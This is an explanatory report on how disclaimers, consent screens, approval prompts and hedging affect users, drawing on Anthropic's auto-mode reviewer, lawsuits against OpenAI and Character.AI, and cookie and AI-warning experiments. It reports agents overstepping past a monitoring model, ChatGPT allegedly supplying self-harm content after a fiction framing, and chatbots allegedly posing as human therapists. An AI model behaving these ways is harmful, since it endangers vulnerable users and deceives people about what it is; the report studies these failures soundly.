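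In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews each risky action and either blocks or allows it. The user hears about it only in some cases, such as after three blocks in a row. The reviewing model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. It blocked 800 that the human tester had approved, while humans caught only 6 that it had missed.

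On those numbers, removing most of the requests made the product safer, even though an auditor who counts approval requests would record a loss. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding auto mode safer, since it reports that teams using it complete about 25% more code changes.

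The reviewer also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends such review for changes to systems that serve customers. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people could be asked fewer, larger questions instead of being removed from the process. Anthropic's study compared auto mode only with the old stream of small questions.

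The product also needs a rule for when nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, when another program starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode, recent versions refuse any action that needs approval unless an existing rule allows it. The opposite default would let those actions run without anyone's approval.

All these figures come from one company and one product for programmers. They may not apply to agents that browse the web, where a request might concern a purchase or an email, which users can understand without knowing any code.

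### Crisis messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. No court had ruled on these allegations as of the latest reports described below.

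According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to answers that also contained harmful information. When Raine wrote that he was about to kill himself, it allegedly responded by gently suggesting that he seek help, then continued the conversation. In one exchange, it at first gave him crisis resources instead of answering his question, but it answered once he said he was building a character. The family alleges that ChatGPT had given him this idea by offering to help if the question was for a piece of writing. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the allegations, the chatbot often did not offer crisis resources.

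In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It pointed out that Raine had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI also argued that he had got around its safeguards by disguising his intentions.

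Both sides agree that crisis messages appeared on the screen, so this case is very different from one in which a warning is hidden behind a "Show more" button. Larger type or a higher position would not have solved the problem the family describes, in which the chatbot recommended help and then said things that undermined that recommendation.

Much of what the complaint describes is therefore a failure of the model. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem on the day of the lawsuit. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, and that ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. The complaint also cites figures that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% in single-message tests but 73.5% in tests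 with several rounds of conversation. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages.

OpenAI ran moderation software, separate from the model, that scored messages for signs of self-harm. The complaint alleges that it flagged 377 of the messages in Raine's conversations, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. It also alleges that nothing in the product ever stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted text. If this is accurate, OpenAI had a warning signal but hadn't connected it to anything that could protect the user. An automatic stop based on these scores would still have missed the last photograph Raine sent, which the complaint says the software scored at 0% for self-harm.

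It isn't clear what the product should have done with the signal, and one teenager's records can't show which response protects more people. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that human review of conversations would raise privacy problems. Ending a conversation could leave a person in danger with no one to talk to. The complaint objects to OpenAI's instructions of May 2024, which replaced a rule to refuse. It quotes them as telling ChatGPT to give such users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The crisis response that OpenAI approves in its *Model Spec* offers sympathy first and the hotline number later, which reflects a belief that an abrupt refusal is itself harmful.

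The numbers in the case can't settle it either. There is no total to compare the "more than 100" referrals with, and the 377 flagged messages can't serve as one because nobody has said how many of the referrals came in reply to them. Working out a rate would require the full conversations, but the transcripts are under seal, and OpenAI has complained that the lawsuit quotes them selectively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

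OpenAI's defense also relies on its terms of use, which were much easier to miss than the crisis messages. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company's arguments that these terms forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and that users agree not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Such terms may help OpenAI in court, but Gray and colleagues list terms and conditions among the places where designers hide information. A teenager in distress is unlikely to have read them.

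In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including Raine's, in one proceeding, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. In August another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, an early step well before a trial, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

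OpenAI has meanwhile changed the product around the model. The family had asked the court to order parental controls and age verification (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*), and OpenAI launched parental controls soon after the suit. ChatGPT also encourages people to take a break during long sessions. At the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI was considering a one-click button for messaging or calling emergency services, friends or family. Such a button would let people act on a crisis message more quickly than a hotline number in a paragraph does.

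### "Not a real person" labels in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, lets people chat with AI characters that may be modeled on fictional figures or play a role such as a therapist. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to George Mason University (2026), her core allegation is that the chatbot's personalized content contributed to his decision to end his life.

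Each chat in the app did carry a fixed disclaimer that everything the characters said was made up. Garcia nevertheless alleged in her complaint that the chatbots passed themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. If so, the user kept receiving new messages that contradicted the unchanging disclaimer beside them.

Blame is harder to divide here than in Raine's case. The app is meant for chatbots that stay in character, so one that insists it is human may be following its assigned role. If so, the product's instructions to the model would be more responsible than the model's training or the screen design. A court record can document that the label and the messages conflicted, but it can't establish which one a particular boy believed.

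Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. According to George Mason University, a chatbot that counts as a product falls under a well-developed and strict body of liability law. Under the judge's approach, missing age checks or a poorly designed warning could count as a defect even if the chatbot's words were protected speech.

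Court filings in January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies and its co-defendants, including Google, so no jury decided whether the label was adequate or whether the app contributed to the death.

The company changed its interface well before then. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced a revised disclaimer in every chat that the AI is not a real person, a notification after an hour of use, and a pop-up that directs users who write certain phrases about self-harm to a suicide prevention line. Some state laws on companion chatbots now call for similar measures. In November 2025, the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Unlike the disclaimer, that rule doesn't depend on a teenager reading a label and believing it over the character, but it does depend on the company identifying who is under 18.

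## Experiments on consent screens and disclosures outside AI

Unlike court records, experiments can compare what people do when they see different versions of the same screen. Many of the experiments that vary placement, folding and typography were done outside AI, on cookie banners, a trial subscription and advertising labels.

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can track the person from site to site. European law requires sites to ask for consent to tracking cookies. The consent pop-up usually has a button to accept and sometimes one to refuse, and regulators have fined companies for making it harder to refuse than to accept.

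### Moving the refusal off the first screen

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular sites in the UK and found that only 12.6% let visitors refuse all tracking in as few clicks as it took to accept it. To test how much this matters, they had 40 participants, all living in the United States, install a browser extension that showed realistic cookie pop-ups on about every fourth page they visited during normal browsing. Each participant saw each of eight designs four times, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across designs.

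Some of the pop-ups offered "accept all" and "reject all" side by side, while others offered only "accept all" and put the option to refuse on a second page, behind a link. Moving that option to the second page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) when the pop-up blocked the page, and by 23.1 points when it was a banner that left the page usable. Blocking the page made no difference to the answers people gave, but it made them more likely to answer. They ignored 106 banners and only 28 blocking pop-ups.

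Nouwens and colleagues also measured how often people opened content hidden behind a link. Participants clicked through to a further page 88 times in 1,280 recorded answers, or about 8% of the time when the link was available. People who saw no refusal button had the most reason to click, but even if all 88 clicks came from them, they opened the second page only about 28% of the time. The researchers conclude that anything out of immediate view "might as well not exist", which slightly overstates their data.

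Most participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. The researchers regard this sample as a best case, because such people should understand consent pop-ups better than the average user. When participants later saw a record of their answers, 11 disagreed that it matched the privacy settings they would ideally have chosen.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, cites two studies that found removing the refusal button from the first page had an effect of 20 to 30 percentage points. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper on writing cookie banners in plain language, describes a study in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected them all and 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

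### Position, highlighting and ticked boxes on a live website

For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran three experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 real visitors, who did not know at first that they were taking part in a study. The first experiment showed 14,135 of them the same two-button cookie notice in one of six positions. When the notice was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 9.6% for a bar across the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar across the top.

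The researchers attribute this result to what the notices covered rather than to how noticeable each position was. The notice in the corner covered the text people had come to read, whereas the bar at the top mostly covered the site's logo. Across the three experiments, 44 of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked the notice said it had distracted them from the website. But 20 of the 49 respondents who hadn't clicked said they had never noticed it, so attention mattered too. Only 110 people answered the survey, so these shares are rough. *SoK* also mentions a later study, mostly of American online workers, in which position had no significant effect.

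In the second experiment, about 36,000 visitors each saw one of nine designs. Where "Accept" was the only option, changing it from a plain text link to a highlighted button raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop computers.

Preselecting options had a much larger effect. Some notices listed types of cookies, or the companies behind them, with a checkbox for each. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

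The paper also reports this contrast as 83.55% against 0.16%, and later work repeats those figures. They cover only visitors who accepted or declined every type of cookie, which excludes the majority, who ignored the notice. Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie banners, gave the researchers records from 2,000 other websites, where the figures were 98.84% and 5.59%. Those websites chose their own designs, so the comparison isn't an experiment, but the records make it unlikely that the result is limited to one German shop.

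After their first experiment, Utz and colleagues enlarged the notice text because a bug had made it tiny on some phones. Interaction then rose, especially on mobile devices, and they think this was probably because the notices were larger. This is weak evidence, since the change applied to everyone at once and the designs changed too. In the third experiment, adding a link to the privacy policy did not significantly change how many people interacted with the notice.

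### Two experiments where habit got in the way

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found no clear effect of design in their first experiment. They asked 228 people in the UK to judge the look of eight invented news sites, each with a cookie request. The requests covered every combination of three design features: "Agree" already selected, "Agree" colored blue, and "Do Not Agree" replaced by "Manage options", which people had to open before they could refuse.

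Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4.0% of them ever varied their answer. With agreement this high, the designs had little room to increase it. Hiding the option to refuse was estimated to multiply the odds of agreeing by about 2.5, but the 95% interval ran from roughly 0.5 to 18. That range is compatible with both no effect and a very large one, so the experiment doesn't contradict Nouwens and colleagues.

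Graßl and colleagues suspected that daily exposure to cookie requests had trained people to agree, so they reversed the designs and tested them on 255 new participants. Agreement was now 53.2%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half. Color had no noticeable effect in either experiment, whereas highlighting had worked on the German site.

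Participants misremembered their choice 15.3% of the time in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first. Some of those who misremembered had probably refused without realizing it. A design that favors privacy can apparently steer inattentive people just as a dark pattern does.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that acceptance rates in such studies are a poor measure of how manipulative a design is if people accept cookies out of habit. It adds that participants may accept more freely because they trust researchers to protect their data. The second objection applies to Nouwens's volunteers but hardly to Utz's visitors, most of whom saw the cookie notice before any mention of a study. *Cookie disclaimers* (2024) similarly found that design plays only a secondary role in the decision for several groups of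 users, although the label on the reject option had a significant effect.

### Hidden prices and repeated obstacles

For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a sample of American adults that matched the online population that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. The participants believed this, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception at the end.

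The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the offer. The control group did not see the dark patterns. In the mild version, "Accept and continue (recommended)" was already selected, and the alternative was "Other options". People who chose "Other options" had to pick a sentence such as "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The aggressive version also showed them up to three screens of text with countdown timers, followed by one more prompt meant to change their minds. Strahilevitz (2022) described the designs and results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator.

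| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version annoyed people, and 11.1% of those who saw it left the survey, compared with 1.5% for the mild version. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without measurable backlash. It combined preselection, a recommendation, a hidden refusal option and an appeal to guilt, so the 15-point difference in acceptance can't be attributed to any one of them.

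A second experiment, with 3,777 people, varied the designs separately. In the hidden-information design, the offer said "free of charge" with an asterisk, and the price was in small gray type at the bottom of the page. Other designs used false scarcity ("We only have three trial memberships left"), claims about how many other people had accepted, or a preselected "accept". Hidden information, obstruction and a trick question were especially effective.

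The trick question asked people whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third (33.4%) answered yes and so accepted it, but only half of those who accepted knew that they had.

The price made little difference to how many people accepted. When it was $8.99 a month, 19.8% accepted, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes the effect of hiding the price harder to interpret. People may react to the existence of a charge and not to its size, or the word "free" may account for much of the effect. Nearly three quarters also said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month, which would make the price matter less to them.

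Hiding information also put people in a better mood than the control version did, so a company that tested such a page for user satisfaction would have kept it. Dark patterns may also harm less educated people more. They raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school education, and from 17.8% to 22% among those with at least a bachelor's degree.

### Labels on advertising

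Advertising labels resemble caveats more than cookie banners do, because they give information without asking for a decision. In December 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of labels on search advertising and "native" advertising, which imitates the news articles or reviews around it. The study was based on tests from 2014 and 2015.

The study used eight web pages, four with search results and four with native ads, half on desktop computers and half on phones. Some participants saw the original pages, and others saw copies on which FTC staff had made the ad labels clearer. *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018), a summary by the law firm DWT, lists the changes. The staff moved labels from below the ad or the top right corner to just above the ad or to its left. They used darker text on a lighter background, added borders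 or shading, and replaced words such as "Sponsored" with "Ad". They used interviews, eye tracking and mouse movements to help judge whether each participant had recognized the advertising.

Recognition of ads rose by 21 percentage points, with similar gains for search and native ads and on both kinds of device. On Google's original shopping page, a small notice in the upper right corner said that merchants had paid for the links. Mouse Print's *Blurred Lines* (2018), a consumer blog's account of the study, reports that few people noticed it.

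The study had only 48 participants, and the people running it judged for themselves whether someone had recognized an ad, as Covington's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018), another law firm's summary, points out. The staff also changed size, color, position and wording together, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from typography, and much of it may have come from plain wording.

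Even with the better labels, many participants missed some of the ads, particularly native ads in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. Others assumed that any search result promoting a business was an ad, including unpaid results. People also spent 21% less time looking at ads with the clearer labels. The study did not establish why, but a company that earns money from those ads has reason to worry.

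### Why small changes to a screen have large effects

Defaults are the most reliable explanation for people's choices on consent screens. Pre-ticked boxes raised acceptance on the German site, and preselecting refusal led Graßl's participants to refuse more often. People may leave a preselected option alone because it saves effort, because they take it for a recommendation, or because they never look at it. The experiments don't separate these reasons.

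Utz and colleagues found that rejection rates on their notices with checkboxes were close to those on the two-button notice, even though refusing took an estimated five or six more clicks. Visitors who saw the checkboxes could tell from the start that they could refuse. In Nouwens's accept-only pop-ups, the option to refuse was one page away, and some participants felt that the pop-up "forced them to accept". The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that hiding an option deters people more than the extra clicking does, although the extra click is often given as the reason that hiding a refusal works so well.

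People also give these screens little attention. In Graßl's first experiment, participants said they had not read the text at all in 40.3% of cases and had read it completely in 10.1%. On the German site, visitors who used the simpler notices typically did so within four or five seconds. Even when Nouwens's pop-ups showed a scrollable list of companies or purposes on the front screen, people did not interact with it 68.6% of the time.

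The evidence is less consistent for visual hierarchy, the use of size, color and position to mark some things as more important than others. Highlighting a button worked on the German site, where it was compared with a plain text link. Graßl changed only the color of a button and found no effect. Visual hierarchy probably matters when size, position and contrast all differ, as in the FTC's study, but a slight change of color is probably too weak to matter much.

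### What carries over to AI answers

Unlike a caveat, which only informs, a consent screen requires a choice. Someone can accept cookies to get rid of a pop-up without believing anything in particular about cookies. To be effective, a caveat in an answer about dizziness has to change how much the reader trusts the answer or what they do the next day. The 22-point effect of moving a refusal button is therefore not an estimate of how many more people would believe an answer if its caveat were collapsed.

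The results also bear on different steps in the chain from a written warning to one that works:

| Result | Step | Nearest counterpart in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| People rarely open a second page (Nouwens and colleagues) | Shown | A caveat behind a "Show more" button |
| Clearer labels help people recognize ads (FTC) | Noticed | An "AI-generated" label or a fixed disclaimer |
| Some visitors never notice a cookie notice (Utz and colleagues) | Noticed | A line of text under the chat box |
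| A price in small gray type raises sign-ups (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | Noticed and acted on, combined | A caveat in small type below the answer |
| Hidden refusals and preselected options change choices (Nouwens and colleagues, Utz and colleagues, Graßl and colleagues) | Acted on, if the product asks for a decision | An agent's request for approval |

The earlier illustration assumed that 30% of users expand a folded answer, which left 5.4% who saw the caveat and acted on it. Replacing the 30% with the 8% who opened a further page of the cookie pop-up would give about 1.4%, but probably more than 8% would expand an AI answer. People open "Show more" on an AI answer to get more of what they came for, while "more options" on a cookie pop-up leads to a chore. They may also care more about a medical symptom than about cookies.

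People who have seen hundreds of cookie banners know that a refusal option probably exists, and some look for it. A reader who sees a complete-looking answer about dizziness has no reason to suspect that a caveat is missing, so more readers may miss a folded caveat than a folded refusal option. The cookie studies support the general claim that a large share of readers miss folded content, but they can't be used to estimate that share for any AI product.

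The evidence on noticing carries over better, because ad labels and AI labels both identify what people are looking at, usually in a few words next to content that interests them more. A small notice in the corner of an AI answer will probably do badly, as Google's did on its shopping page. But the FTC measured only recognition, and someone can recognize that an answer is AI-written and still follow it.

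Luguri and Strahilevitz's hidden price is the closest parallel to a buried caveat. The price limits the word "free" in roughly the way that a caveat limits a diagnosis, and the experiment measured what people decided rather than what they reported noticing. Hiding the price changed their decisions, so at least some people must have been willing to act on it when they saw it. However, they decided immediately, on the same page, by explicitly accepting or declining. A person who reads a medical answer may decide hours later whether to call a doctor, and no button records that decision.

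The consent experiments apply fairly directly to AI agents' requests for approval, because users have to make a choice. An agent that preselected "always allow", or put "deny" behind a menu, would probably get more approvals without making users more careful. Graßl's first experiment is a warning against testing this by measuring only the overall approval rate. Claude Code's users already accept more than nine in ten of its requests, so a worse design could hardly raise that rate, and the test would find almost no effect. The harm would come from approving the few requests that people should refuse, so researchers would have to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic's study did, and compare how many people catch them under each design.

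## Experiments on warnings and expressed doubt in AI answers

To test whether warnings change how much people trust AI answers, researchers show people answers with and without a warning and record what they decide. Most of these studies look for overreliance, which means acting on a wrong answer. The more careful ones also count how often people reject a correct answer, since a warning that made people distrust everything would also reduce overreliance.

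### Fixed disclaimers in plain view

Warning labels on chatbots may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), a trade report for corporate IT departments. It summarizes a June 2026 research review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, which focuses on chatbots that speak for an organization, such as a hospital or an airline. The review concludes that general warnings about errors had "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures it covered.

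The review is more hopeful about other measures than the trade report suggests. TechRepublic mentions only limited evidence that citing sources helps, but Blanchard and colleagues list citations among the cues with more reliable effects, because they make an answer easier to check. They also call it promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, which the trade report doesn't mention. But the evidence on warnings is thin, since only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning or disclaimer.

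Two of those three studies used the wording of ChatGPT's own warning and found no benefit. In a randomized trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, which Blanchard and colleagues summarize, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its advice.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), American adults read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics. Some then saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone answered questions about economic policy and about their trust in AI. The disclaimer had no significant effect on either. But each of the six groups had only about 100 people, and a Bayesian analysis favored "no effect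 on trust" over "some effect" by only about 1.6 to 1, so the experiment may have missed a small effect.

Another group in the same experiment first read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems get things wrong. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as before. People can evidently become more suspicious of AI in general without doubting the particular text they are reading. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues reduced the article's influence by correcting its claims.

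Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found some benefit from a disclaimer. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school entrance exam and asked them to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong.

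One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been less certain of its wording, and a fourth saw reasoning that led toward an answer without stating it. The results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, were as follows:

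| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Resisted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

To measure how well people told good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement (p = 0.04). The other two designs made people better at resisting wrong advice but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, though that drop was not significant here.

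No design improved the ratio on the jars. Leaving the answer implicit cut the share of people who moved toward helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and highlighting made people less likely to adopt helpful advice in full. The disclaimer made people give the AI's estimate less weight but did not make them better at judging when it was useful.

The positive result for the disclaimer is fragile. The researchers made three dozen such comparisons and, as their preregistered plan specified, did not correct for multiple comparisons. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right at the end. Still, the disclaimer had advantages over the usual line under a chat box, because it came directly after the advice, in the AI's own voice, and in wording the participants had probably never seen.

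Several other experiments measured opinions or intentions instead of decisions. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues studied 508 people who read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the uncertain quality of the chatbot's training data did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more.

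Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, got a more encouraging result from 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. All of them saw screenshots of the same two AI answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about sleep and fatigue. Half of the participants also saw source labels and a short panel under each answer. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader's circumstances, and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals where appropriate.

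Adding source labels and a panel recommending verification raised people's intention to verify the answer from 4.41 to 4.72 on a 7-point scale. Their intention to rely on it barely changed, from 5.03 to 4.97. The questions about verification came right after the panel, so some people may simply have repeated its advice. The labels and the panel always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The labels were also generic ("authoritative source A") and didn't correspond to any real source.

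Yu and colleagues also recorded how many people opened a small folded panel of source information below the survey questions. Of those who had seen the additions, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.76, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 3.27, so the difference could be due to chance. Both shares are closer to the 30% we assumed in the earlier illustration of a folded caveat than to the 8% from the cookie pop-ups. But the panel contained no caveat, and people taking a survey may open things they would otherwise ignore.

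*But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026), found that disclaimers had mixed effects. The researchers showed 115 people 15 short medical conversations with a chatbot, seven with a disclaimer, and asked whether they would seek a second opinion. The disclaimers differed in wording, everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and the researchers did not vary disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone. If people responded differently to two conversations, the cause could therefore be the illness, the quality of the advice or the disclaimer.

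The survey is more useful as evidence of why people might need a warning. It found that 35.7% of participants agreed that advice about a headache with visual disturbance was accurate, although the researchers had classed it as inaccurate. For advice about heartburn that the researchers had also classed as inaccurate, the share was 11.3%. No clinician had checked these classifications.

### Moving the disclaimer

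Todkar (2026) varied the position of a disclaimer in *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory survey. The 52 participants rated paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had no disclaimer, one at the end in ordinary type, one at the end in bold, or a banner at the top. They also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for ordinary type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and position had no statistically significant effect.

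The survey doesn't show that the disclaimer's position is irrelevant. People who saw no disclaimer still gave its influence an average rating of 3.12, so the question can't have measured that influence. The survey also seems to have used a different paragraph for each combination of topic, position and persuasive language. If so, differences between the texts could have hidden or mimicked an effect of position.

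The paragraphs in Todkar's study were only about 80 to 110 words long, and the disclaimer was in plain view in every position tested. Google's folded health disclaimer was much harder to reach.

### Why people stop noticing, and why some feel reassured

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequences. A person who has read "AI can make mistakes" under 500 answers, most of them fine, has learned that the line doesn't help predict whether the next answer is wrong, and may eventually stop noticing it. Researchers call this banner blindness for parts of a web page and alarm fatigue for warnings.

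The experiments on AI disclaimers provide little direct evidence of habituation because they were too short. Bo and colleagues suggested that their disclaimer might lose its effect in daily use, but their participants answered only four questions. Todkar interprets the ratings for paragraphs about AI as a sign of banner blindness because the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, but a gap of 0.01 on a doubtful measure doesn't support that. The best measurement of habituation is still Anthropic's coding study, in which testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more approval requests.

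Habituation could still explain part of the pattern. The two experiments that used ChatGPT's familiar disclaimer found no effect, while those that found some effect used new wording. Many participants may have learned to ignore ChatGPT's disclaimer before the study began. If so, new wording would also lose its effect once a product showed it every day. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only when errors are likely. Medical disclaimers in models' answers have become rare since 2022, which could make the remaining ones more noticeable, but these experiments didn't test that.

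Some users trust an AI more because of a disclaimer that was meant to make them cautious. One of Todkar's respondents felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. People often treat an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty, since someone who wanted to mislead them would have hidden it. That inference works poorly for a fixed disclaimer, because the product shows it with good and bad answers alike.

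This reaction seems real but uncommon. No warning significantly raised trust on average in the experiments described here, and in Yu and colleagues' study the additions slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived trustworthiness, from 5.39 to 5.20 out of 7. Remarks from a few respondents can show how a warning might backfire, but not how often it does.

### Doubt in the model's own words

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". When a model hedges only some of its answers, the reader learns something about each one. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on hedges that later work builds on.

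Researchers asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical.

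| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (same answer by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. Even with hedges, people who used the AI did no better than people without it, who mostly searched the web themselves. This is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

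The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They still helped, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Checking helps most when an answer is wrong and usually does little harm otherwise.

An exploratory analysis separates cases where the AI was wrong from cases where it was right. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0%, and an impersonal one raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. The hedges thus prevented about 15% and 23%, respectively, of the mistakes people otherwise made. Those figures are similar to the 20% of people who acted on a visible caveat in the earlier illustration. When the AI was right, first-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points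 and impersonal ones by about 12.

In these figures, impersonal hedges had more effect when they appeared, but the first-person group did better overall. The answers without a hedge may explain why. When such an answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. An AI that sometimes says "I'm not sure" may make people more cautious for the rest of the session, whereas "it's not clear" seems to affect only the answer it appears in. People's comments fit this explanation. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed the question or conflicting sources.

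Companies have a reason to dislike the more effective wording, because it lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not. A few participants also suspected that the AI hedged to avoid liability or to appear thoughtful. Kim and colleagues note that people who interpret hedges this way might not become more careful.

### The same answer with different displays of uncertainty

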